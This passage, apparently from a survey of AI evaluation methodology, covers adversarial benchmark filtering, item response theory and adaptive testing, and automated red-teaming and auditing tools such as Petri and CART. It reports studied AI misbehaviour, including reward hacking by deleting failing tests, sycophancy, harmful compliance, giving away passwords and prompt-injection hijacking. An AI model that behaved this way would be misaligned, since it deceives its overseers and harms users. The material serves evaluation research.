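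Later models score far higher. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5 on the full exam, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o. They list models released after the exam separately because the developers of those models had access to the questions. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on 2,158 text-only questions.

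The filter makes the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look larger than it would on unfiltered questions. In the earlier example, replacing M with N would have raised the score from 18% to 43.6% without any gain in overall ability. Real progress surely accounts for much of the rise from 2.7% to 25.3%, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Comparisons among the later models are safer, since none of them was used in the filter. A model may still be at a disadvantage if it shares weaknesses with a filtering model from the same company.

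The exam's answer key also contains errors. The organisers told reviewers that they need not verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Its reviewers picked questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the figure may not hold for the whole exam. Errors matter more as scores rise. If 15% of the answers were wrong, a model that always gave the right answer would score about 85%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers.

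The exam's organisers hold back a set of private questions to detect models that have learned the public ones. If the private questions also passed through the filter, they would not reveal its effect. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, reports no scores on the private questions.

### Several models in the loop

Using several models in the filter makes the test less dependent on the gaps of any one of them. Suppose the builders in the example keep a question only if both M and N fail it. About 282 questions remain, and M and N each score 16% on a retest. But suppose a third model, K, knows half of the questions in each row of the table. K scores the same as the other two on the full set, but 50% on the filtered one. The filtered test is now fair between M and N, but unfair to both when they are compared with models that weren't used in the filter. Phang and colleagues note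 that combining adversaries would also cost more and would still favour examples on which people disagree.

*ARCH-B* (2026) describes a test of whether questions chosen with four screening models are also hard for other models. Models outside the screen averaged 28.65% on the questions that no screening model had answered correctly, 41.38% where one had, and 59.02% where two had. This is good evidence that the questions are hard in general, although the hardest group had only 33 questions. It doesn't rule out a disadvantage for the screening models. In the earlier example, N also does worse on the questions M failed (43.6%) than on those M got right (56.4%), yet the filter puts M 25.6 points behind an equally able model.

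### Leaving out a model's own questions

If different models screened different questions, an evaluator can score each model only on the questions that other models screened. This works if the models are equally able. But the questions left after a stronger model's screening are harder, so weaker models get a harder test.

For example, suppose M usually answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly, including all 500 that N usually answers correctly. On the full set, M would score 66% and N 50%. M scores about 47% on the questions that N failed, and N scores about 22% on those that M failed, so the gap grows from 16 points to 25. A better comparison uses questions screened by a third model, preferably one not closely related to either. The exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam can't be used this way to compare the models in its filter, because a question was kept only if every model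 that tried it got it wrong.

### Comparing models with people

Another option is to keep questions that models find hard and people do not. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *ADVSCORE*, propose a measure of how well a dataset does this. They use item response theory, which estimates people's and models' abilities and the difficulty of questions from their answers. For each question, they take the probability that the ablest human answers correctly and subtract the same probability for the ablest model. The average of these differences is the margin μ, and the full measure is

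AdvScore = μ × (κ + δ),

where κ is higher if the questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones, and δ is higher if the questions vary in difficulty for people.

The margin was 0.39 for the written version of AdvQA, a set of trivia questions the team had collected, and 0.03, −0.01 and −0.03 for three older datasets. Sung and colleagues note that the older datasets may once have been adversarial but are hardly so for the models they tested. The comparison somewhat favours AdvQA, because the team had used AdvScore to reward the people who wrote its questions.

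Because μ depends on the most able model, a question that only M fails adds little to μ if N is just as able. A question with a wrong answer key also adds little, because people fail it too. AdvScore therefore discourages two of the faults that filtering produces, but it doesn't check whether the remaining questions are equally fair to M and N. It also needs many human answers, which would be hard to collect for an exam that covers more than a hundred specialist subjects.

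### Curves by difficulty

An evaluator can also report a model's score separately at each level of difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, write the overall score as

Σ p(h) × R(h),

where p(h) is the share of questions with difficulty h and R(h) is the model's score on them. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. It scores 65% on an adversarial benchmark that is half easy and half hard. If the original data were 80% easy, the evaluator can calculate that the model would have scored 80% on them.

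The calculation requires the benchmark's questions at each difficulty level to be representative of the original questions at that level. This is true when builders draw more questions at random from the harder levels, for example. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call such a benchmark recoverable. They add that the difficulty ratings should come from models built with techniques that predate the adversarial benchmark.

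Selecting questions because one model failed them breaks this condition. In the first example, the 200 questions that only M can answer and the 200 that only N can answer are equally hard for the two models together, but the filter keeps 20 of M's and 180 of N's. If an evaluator sorts the kept questions by how many of the two models can answer them and restores the original proportions, M scores 37% and N scores 63%, though both should score 50%.

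More data on the kept questions would not show what the filter removed. For example, a public table of answers to Phan and colleagues' questions covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, with 39% of the entries filled in. Evaluators could use it to estimate the difficulty of the kept questions, but not to identify the removed ones.

Builders can prevent this loss by saving a random sample of the rejected questions and testing every model on them too. In the example, M scores 18% on the kept questions and would score 82% on the rejected ones, while N would score 43.6% and 56.4%. The filter kept half the questions, so the two groups get equal weight, and both models average 50%. The hard questions can still separate the strongest models. The combined score shows how much of a model's deficit comes from the filter.

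## Can models that answered different questions be put on one scale?

Many exams give candidates different questions on purpose. In a *computerised adaptive test*, software chooses each question, or block of questions, based on the candidate's earlier answers, much as the oral examiner did. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, used a design of this kind in 2018 (Dai, 2021). People widely accept scores from these tests as a fair basis for comparison, even though the tests adapt to the candidate.

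*Item response theory*, the method behind AdvScore, justifies comparing models that answered different questions. It puts test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of each question, or *item*, on the same scale.

### Ability and difficulty

In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

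Suppose model A gets 50% on items of difficulty 2, and model B gets 70% on items of difficulty 0. A's ability is then 2. Rearranging the formula gives B's ability as 0 + ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A is the abler model, although it has the lower raw score. The formula also predicts how each would do on the other's items:

| | A's items (difficulty 2) | B's items (difficulty 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 88% (predicted) |
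| Model B | 24% (predicted) | 70% |

The two predictions are the crossed scores S(B, A) and S(A, B), which an evaluator would otherwise have to measure with a replay. The difficulties in the example are realistic, since *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimates difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 for multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

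The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination*, a, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, compared with 73% when a = 1. A three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses.

### How an adaptive test works

Before the test, many other test-takers answer the items, and the testers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results. This step is called *calibration*. The software then repeats a short loop for each new test-taker:

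1. Start from a provisional ability, usually the average of the calibration group.
2. Choose the unused item with the most *Fisher information*, a²P(1 − P), at the current estimate.
3. Record the answer and estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. Stop when the standard error, 1/√(total information), falls below a set limit, or when the test reaches its maximum length.

An item is most informative when the test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11.1. With a discrimination of 1, that takes 45 items if the test-taker has an even chance on each, or 234 if the chance is 95%. With a discrimination of 2, 12 even-chance items are enough.

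If the matching works well, everyone gets about half the items right, so raw scores reveal almost nothing.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six others at 61 to 94 stages of their training. To check the results, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much the scores fluctuated from one stage to the next. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

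| Items and scoring | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random items, raw score | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 random items, raw score | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 random items, ability estimate | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 adaptive items, ability estimate | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, nearly all of the small gain in predicting ranks comes from the ability estimate, and all of the drop in fluctuation comes from adaptive selection. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. Its 100-item tests from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

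*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and stopped each test when the standard error of the ability estimate reached a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the test for HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, used 41 of 5,600 items on average. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. If the standard error of 0.1 were accurate, the average difference would be only about 0.08, so the stopping rule seems to have understated the error here.

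The reduction in items is also smaller when compared with a random sample instead of the whole benchmark. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentages, the 41 items predicted the full HellaSwag score to within 2.0 points on average, and 100 random items predicted it to within 2.4.

Ranking by ability instead of raw score moved 23% to 31% of the models by more than ten places, though ten places is a small shift among 3,000 models. Two models that both scored 83.3% on one benchmark had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder, more discriminating items. The new rankings seem to be more than noise, because when Li and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, the ability rankings from the two halves agreed more closely than the raw-score rankings did.

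Adaptive tests can also use partial scores, such as a grade for a summary. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-parameter curve but treats it as the expected score, μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It assumes scores have variance kμ(1 − μ) around μ, and estimates the noise level k for each task and scoring method. The paper's software ranks several models at once. It stops testing a model when that model's order relative to its neighbours is sufficiently certain, and favours cheaper models when more evidence is needed.

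Balkır and colleagues ranked groups of four models on nine combinations of task and scoring method, using 2% of the items. Agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. Without ties, this would mean that about 88% of pairs were in the right order instead of 81%. The software classified 51% of pairs as too close to rank and ordered about 99% of the others correctly. A fixed set of highly discriminating items did nearly as well, with a tau of 0.71. Calibration requires full results from many models, and Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings outweigh this initial work only after about 70 further evaluations.

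The results for safety tests are more mixed. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive selection on six existing benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, the ranking from six adaptively selected prompts, out of 5,694, had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. But on SafetyBench, with about 3,000 items, random selection reached 0.97 and adaptive selection only 0.82.

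### When different items are comparable

A short test can reproduce a benchmark's ranking without putting models on a sound common scale. For that, four conditions have to hold:

- Other test-takers have answered the items beforehand, so that their difficulties are known.
- A single ability explains how test-takers do on all the items.
- Each item is equally difficult for every test-taker of the same ability.
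- The choice of items depends only on recorded answers.

Simulations cannot show that real models meet these conditions. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), for example, compares raw averages with ability estimates on synthetic data generated from the two-parameter model, which assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone.

Calibration is weakest for the newest and strongest models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which every calibration model failed all get practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly gives these items to a stronger model, but their difficulty estimates can't be used to separate the harder ones from the easier ones. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126 for later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models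 at random.

There are also few models to calibrate on. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that the error in item difficulty shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking one model repeatedly does not add independent test-takers. In simulations from *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), calibration needed 30 to 60 times fewer models when evaluators could see the probability each model gave to the right answer. But many commercial systems do not reveal these probabilities.

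The scoring method has to stay the same too. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards and found that one leaderboard's data tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. Much of the difference arose because one leaderboard recorded whether the model's answer was right, while the other recorded the probability of the right answer.

Both formulas give each model a single ability, so if A's is higher than B's, A has the better chance on every item. Real systems do not always behave this way. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, Opus gave away the password far more often than Gemini but resisted the forged reviews far better. No single resistance score for each model can explain both results. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn that a model may refuse direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection.

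Assuming a single ability can be reasonable on narrower tests. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that language models may differ mainly along one dimension because developers train them all to predict internet text. Hofmann and colleagues also got better results with one ability per benchmark than with either several abilities or one ability for all six benchmarks. But good predictions don't prove that a benchmark measures only one thing, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that methods that assume a single ability cannot detect whether the benchmark combines several.

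Adaptive selection makes this problem worse because one model may get mostly law questions and another mostly mathematics. Li and colleagues recommend controlling the mix of topics.

**Equal difficulty.** An item shows *differential item functioning* if groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for this in about 100 models that answered the same questions in several languages. They put the languages on one scale using *anchor items*, whose difficulty ranking changed little between languages. Even after this adjustment, 48.3% of the other items on a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English.

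The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 units of difficulty, which could be enough to remove the difference between A and B in the first example. If every item B answered were 1.14 units harder for B than its calibrated difficulty, B's true ability would be 1.99, about the same as A's. In practice, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Difficulty was still the most stable property of the items. Discrimination varied much more between languages, with an average correlation of only about 0.10. This is a particular problem for adaptive tests, because their rule for choosing items uses the square of discrimination. The study covered only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

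Dhar and colleagues compared languages rather than model makers, but *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports that some items reproducibly favour particular model families. Overall results can still carry over well between makers. When Balkır and colleagues calibrated their items on three companies' models and ranked models from three others, the average tau was 0.76. The average for the fixed set of discriminating items fell to 0.63, and on one task that set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order. Items that builders chose because one model failed them are an obvious risk.

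Statistics alone cannot detect every shift in item difficulty. If every item were one unit harder for B, the answers would look the same as if B's ability were one unit lower. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that testers need some way to link the groups, such as anchor items, before they can tell harder items from lower ability. Someone therefore has to judge which items are equally hard for both groups.

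**Choosing items from recorded answers.** An adaptive test can choose items based on a model's earlier answers without biasing the estimate of its ability, θ, because those answers are in the record. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probability of choosing each item, given the earlier answers, and the probability of each answer, given θ. The item-choice probabilities do not depend on θ, so they do not affect which value of θ fits best. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) examines when testers can ignore the reasons for unanswered items, including in adaptive tests. The argument is less secure when there are several abilities, a problem that *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption on Full-Information Maximum Likelihood Method* (Han and Guo) studies.

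*A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn) calls selection *internal* if it depends on earlier answers in the test and *external* if it depends on other information. External information can badly distort a red-team result, as in the earlier example of a team that had spent a year on one system and already knew which attacks would fail. Even when selection is internal, each model gets its own sequence of items, which makes results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, notes this problem and therefore calls for complete logs.

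### Why new attacks have no known difficulty

A red-teamer who writes an attack for one system creates an item that no other system has faced. Let θ now stand for a system's ability to resist attacks, and b for how hard an attack is to resist. Only the difference θ − b can be estimated from the results. In the earlier red-team example, A resisted 60% of the attacks developed against it and B resisted 70% of its own set, so the differences are 0.41 for A and 0.85 for B. B's ability is 0.44 higher if the two sets are equally hard to resist, but A's is 0.56 higher if the attacks on A are one unit harder.

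Replaying each system's attacks against the other supplies the missing answers but may not put both systems on one scale. B resisted 85% of the attacks written for A, which puts B ahead by 1.33. A resisted 90% of the attacks written for B, which puts A ahead by 1.35. No single pair of abilities fits both results, because each set of attacks is harder for the system it was written for.

An evaluator could estimate how hard the new attacks are to resist by trying them on a panel of other systems. But the panel would resist many attacks that exploit faults particular to the target system. Those attacks would then seem easy to resist, and the target would score too low for failing them. In a comparison of two targets, these errors would cancel out only if the attackers had tailored their attacks equally well to both.

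So far, predicting an attack's difficulty from its wording is unreliable. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), language models estimated the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. Their best agreement with the real difficulty levels was 0.578, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper concludes that a question's text is probably not enough to predict its difficulty. Attacks may be even harder to judge, since their difficulty also depends on the system they target.

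Evaluators could limit a test to a bank of calibrated attacks and let software choose among them, as Spagliardi and colleagues did with existing prompts. But such a test misses whatever a new attack would reveal. In CAISI's hijacking tests, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

Evaluators could also calibrate the attackers instead of their attacks. They would run each attacking program against many systems, estimate its overall strength, and treat its whole search as one item. They would still have to check that the attackers keep roughly the same order of strength against different systems. The cycles among Go programs show that this is not guaranteed. The formulas also assume that, for a given ability, one answer does not change the chance of the next. This may not hold for attacks in a conversation, because a system that has given way once may be easier to push further.

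## What happens when an AI auditor writes the test as it goes?

In some tests, a second AI model, the *auditor*, holds a conversation with the system under test, the *target*, and writes its side as the conversation happens. The auditor plays the user and everything else the target interacts with. Petri is a widely used tool for such audits. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it, and Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, has taken over its development. An auditor can work through hundreds of scenarios without a person writing each message, but the test each target takes depends partly on its own replies.

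### How Petri runs an audit

Every audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* asks the auditor to play someone near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support destructive plans. The audit then has five steps:

1. The auditor plans a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents any software tools the scenario needs and sends a first message as the user. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
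2. The target replies. It sees the messages and tools but not the seed instruction.
3. The auditor reads the reply and chooses what happens next, such as another message from the user or an invented result from one of the tools.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the limit, which is normally 30 turns.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, giving reasons for each score.

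Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 dimensions. One dimension is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

At step 3 the auditor can also *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. The abandoned branch then remains only in the auditor's context. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings account and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The seed in the example includes an instruction to roll back freely whenever the target declines or responds lukewarmly.

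Two targets with the same seed therefore soon end up in different conversations. A target that refuses gets the softened request, while one that agrees gets a follow-up question and may never see the softened version. The conversations also differ by chance, because the auditor may open differently each time.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two audits that diverged widely. In both, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's audit, emissions crossed the threshold, no manager was reachable, and the only operator in the control room asked the model to act. It alerted the regulator. In GPT-5.5's audit, emissions stayed within the permit and the plant manager remained reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left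 the other decisions to management. As Ahlqvist and colleagues point out, this doesn't tell us whether GPT-5.5 would have acted as Sonnet did in Sonnet's situation, which is what the missing result, S(GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6), would measure.

The targets also influenced these audits because a copy of each target commented on the auditor's drafts to make the scenarios more realistic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the purpose of the seed in about 9% of its comments, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5's audits strayed much further from their seeds. In a small follow-up, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed closer to the seeds when Opus wrote the comments instead. An evaluator comparing targets should therefore use the same model to write the comments for all of them.

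### Why rollback turns a frequency into a search result

Without rollback, each audit is a single attempt, so the share of audits in which the target misbehaves estimates how often this auditor, working from these seeds, gets it to misbehave. With rollback, the auditor can keep trying until the target misbehaves, so the result also depends on the number of branches. As with repeated attacks, a 10% chance of misbehavior per branch becomes 41% over five independent branches and 61% over nine. The real chance may be higher, because the auditor learns from the branches it abandons.

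The judge reads all the branches of an audit together. In Meridian Labs' example, the target gets 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped after the auditor softened the request. The score reflects what the auditor managed to find, and the target might have firmly refused a user who asked only once.

Rollback can also give targets different numbers of attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues switched it off for most of their work, to simplify measurement. In one experiment they switched it back on and gave the auditor 235 turns for every target. The median audit had five branches for GPT-5.5, eight for Sonnet 4.6 and nine for Opus 4.8. They then compared the most concerning branch of each audit with an ordinary single-branch audit, using a scale from 0 to 1 and counting only branches that stayed close to the seed:

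| Target | Single-branch audit | Most concerning branch |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Some of the increase may come from longer conversations, and some from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the second effect for realism. A copy of the target compared each branch with genuine conversations and chose the one that looked more real. Sonnet's most realistic branches won 25.8% of the comparisons used to select them, but only 17.6% when selection and scoring used separate comparisons.

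### How much depends on the auditor

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to study whether extra material makes an auditor more effective. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which makes four auditor-target pairs. The targets played coding agents, and the audits looked for three behaviours:

- *Harmful compliance* is following harmful instructions that arrive among harmless tasks.
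- *Reward hacking* here means making a project's checks pass without doing the work.
- *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

The auditor had 60 turns. It received no extra material, a real open-source codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Slater and colleagues ran about 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judges. The average scores for reward hacking, from 1 to 10, were:

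| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The codebase lowered the scores sharply when Grok was the auditor. GPT-5.6's audits already scored close to the minimum, so their scores couldn't fall much further. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor to less productive scenarios, or that the targets cheat less in realistic settings. The judges rated Grok's scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

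The transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs, but this may not mean that the auditors had learned the targets' habits. Those auditors had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, it produced most of the same rise. The abstract mentions an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug, so it may have given the auditors a better idea of what to look for. With another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, while a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs.

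Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The results for harmful compliance cover only Grok's audits, because safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from acting as the auditor in two of the three conditions. An auditor's own restrictions can therefore limit which comparisons are possible.

The choice of auditor can also decide which target looks worse. Without extra material, if Grok audited DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 audited Grok, the reward-hacking scores would be 3.9 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Grok. Swapping the auditors would give 1.7 for DeepSeek and 4.8 for Grok.

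We might hope to correct for this by estimating how tough each auditor is and adjusting every target's score by the same amount. The sycophancy scores without extra material show why this can fail:

| | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 as auditor | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Grok as auditor | 7.40 | 2.35 |

Replacing GPT-5.6 with Grok as the auditor raises DeepSeek's score by 1.70 and lowers Grok's by 1.00, so no single adjustment fits both targets. Four auditor-target pairs are too few to tell whether this happened because Grok was auditing a copy of itself.

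Slater and colleagues therefore treat each auditor-target pair as its own factor in the analysis. They reason that the auditor and target build the conversation together, and either can send it in a very different direction. Their statistical model predicts the odds of exceeding any given score from the sum

η = β_r + γ_p + δ_{r,p},

where β_r is the general effect of the extra material r, γ_p is the starting level of the pair p, and δ_{r,p} lets the material have a different effect in each pair. A larger η makes high scores more likely.

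The last term matters in practice. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek was more sycophantic than Grok, scoring 5.70 to Grok's 3.35. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.10 and Grok 5.00. The 95% confidence intervals for these two scores overlap, so we can't conclude that the order reversed, but the codebase clearly didn't affect both targets the same way.

### What the CART search counts

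CART, the red-teaming software that favours risk categories with past failures, adapts from one test to the next. Its *challenger*, the model that writes the tests, receives earlier results and may start from a stored test case.

To measure what adapting adds, Zhang and colleagues also sent stored cases to the targets unchanged and scored the answers with the same judge. They used three collections with 4,090 cases in total. Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate than the fixed cases for every target tested both ways. The difference was largest for agents with tools, where the fixed cases found almost no failures. The study did not produce one general safety ranking, because the targets' order changed between collections even though they all faced the same challenger and judge.

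Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates don't measure how often a target fails in use. Because the search focuses on weaknesses, it can also change how targets rank. Suppose target A fails half the tests in one of 12 risk categories and none in the others, while target B fails 10% in every category. If the tests cover the categories evenly, A fails about 4% of them and B fails 10%. If the search puts two-thirds of A's tests in its weak category, A fails 33% and B still fails 10%. An evaluator could use the records to weight the categories equally, but this would not fully undo the selection, because the challenger also builds on earlier failures within each category.

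In the 49 pairings of challenger and judge on Kimi K2.6, Zhang and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation in failure rates to the challenger, 5.6% to the judge and 20.5% to particular combinations of the two. The 20.5% includes chance variation, because each pairing ran only once.

The choice of judge has a small effect on average, but it can have a large effect in a particular pairing. With GPT-5.5 as the challenger, Kimi's failure rate was 27.7% when Claude was the judge and 77.0% when Gemini was. Differences in strictness may not fully explain this gap, because six other models agreed with 98.9% of the pass-or-fail verdicts when they reviewed 282 finished judgements from a different run. In CART, the judge's verdicts also determine which weaknesses the software pursues. Longer runs would probably not have closed the gap, since none of the seven failure rates with this challenger moved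 by more than 1.5 percentage points between the 225th and 285th tests.

Results do not always depend this much on the auditing models. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes a check in which two models swapped the roles of scenario writer and judge. The measured presence of a harmful behaviour stayed between 89.6% and 99.5%. But the check covered only one small target model and one behaviour, and the scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to differ.

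### Designs for comparing targets

Giving every target the same seeds is a good start, because it holds the subject matter constant and lets an evaluator compare targets seed by seed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other. Their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. If the targets have different weaknesses, relative scores can also depend on the mix of seeds, so an evaluator should report results for each group of seeds as well.

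Even with the same seeds, a different style of audit can change how models compare. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores for concerning behaviour in ordinary audits, but when Ahlqvist and colleagues made the audits more realistic, Sonnet's score rose and GPT-5.5's fell. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had mostly been drastic action under pressure, and the realistic audits applied less pressure. Sonnet more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and the realistic audits contained more such requests.

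Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends keeping the scoring rules unchanged and checking for failed audits, such as conversations stuck in a loop, before comparing scores. It advises evaluators to drop or rerun the failures. Rerunning is safer because, if the auditor fails mostly on the seeds where one target is weakest, dropping those audits makes that target look better. An evaluator who has to drop an audit should drop the same seed for every target.

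When several auditors each audit every target, no target gets an easier auditor than another. Anthropic did this with 181 seeds and two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. This produced 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. But these scores come from only two auditors, and a third might rank the targets differently. As with red teams, more tests by the same auditors would not show whether this is so, so an evaluator should report the results for each auditor as well as the average.

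Switching off rollback makes the score closer to a frequency but misses failures that appear only on a second try. Audits can still differ in length. In the ordinary single-branch audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.5's audits reached the 30-turn limit, compared with 6% of Opus 4.8's. Petri can also repeat each seed and report the mean or maximum score, but choosing the maximum turns the result back into a search. An evaluator who wants both a frequency and a search can run single-branch audits first, then a separate search with the same number of branches for every target.

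Like human checkers, the judge should not know which target it is scoring. Hiding the name may not be enough, because transcripts from different targets can contain different evidence. The judges used by Ahlqvist and colleagues could read all of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning but only summaries of Opus 4.8's, and they sometimes saw no reasoning for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A judge that looks for deception in the reasoning has less evidence for the last two. It may also make different mistakes on different systems, so people still need to check a sample from each. If the comparison is meant to cover only behaviour, the auditor should not know the target's name either.

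### The flaw in replaying a conversation

Replaying finished transcripts gives every target the same messages. This allows a fair comparison when the test is a single prompt, but in a conversation the auditor's later messages respond to words that the new target never said.

Suppose target A agreed to plan the trip to Nevada, and the user thanked it for the route and asked how to sell the car. Target B would have told the user to call a friend instead. If an evaluator replays the user's messages and lets B write its own replies, the user thanks B for a route it never gave. If the evaluator keeps A's replies in the record, the conversation makes sense, but B has to continue from a promise that A made. B may go along because it appears to have agreed already, or it may change course and look better than it would have in its own conversation. Neither version shows what the auditor would have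 said after B refused, and B's real weakness may lie in how it would have responded.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how inherited replies affect models' scores in role-playing conversations in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages, and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's replies. Four models then continued the conversations from various points. Compared with the original history, the better version raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse version lowered it by about 0.13. A model's score on a replayed conversation therefore depends partly on who wrote the earlier replies.

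Replay can still answer a narrower question. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations to study how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. It defines this effect only for the recorded user messages, so it excludes any effect from the user adapting later messages to different replies. External regret also leaves out how the environment would have adapted.

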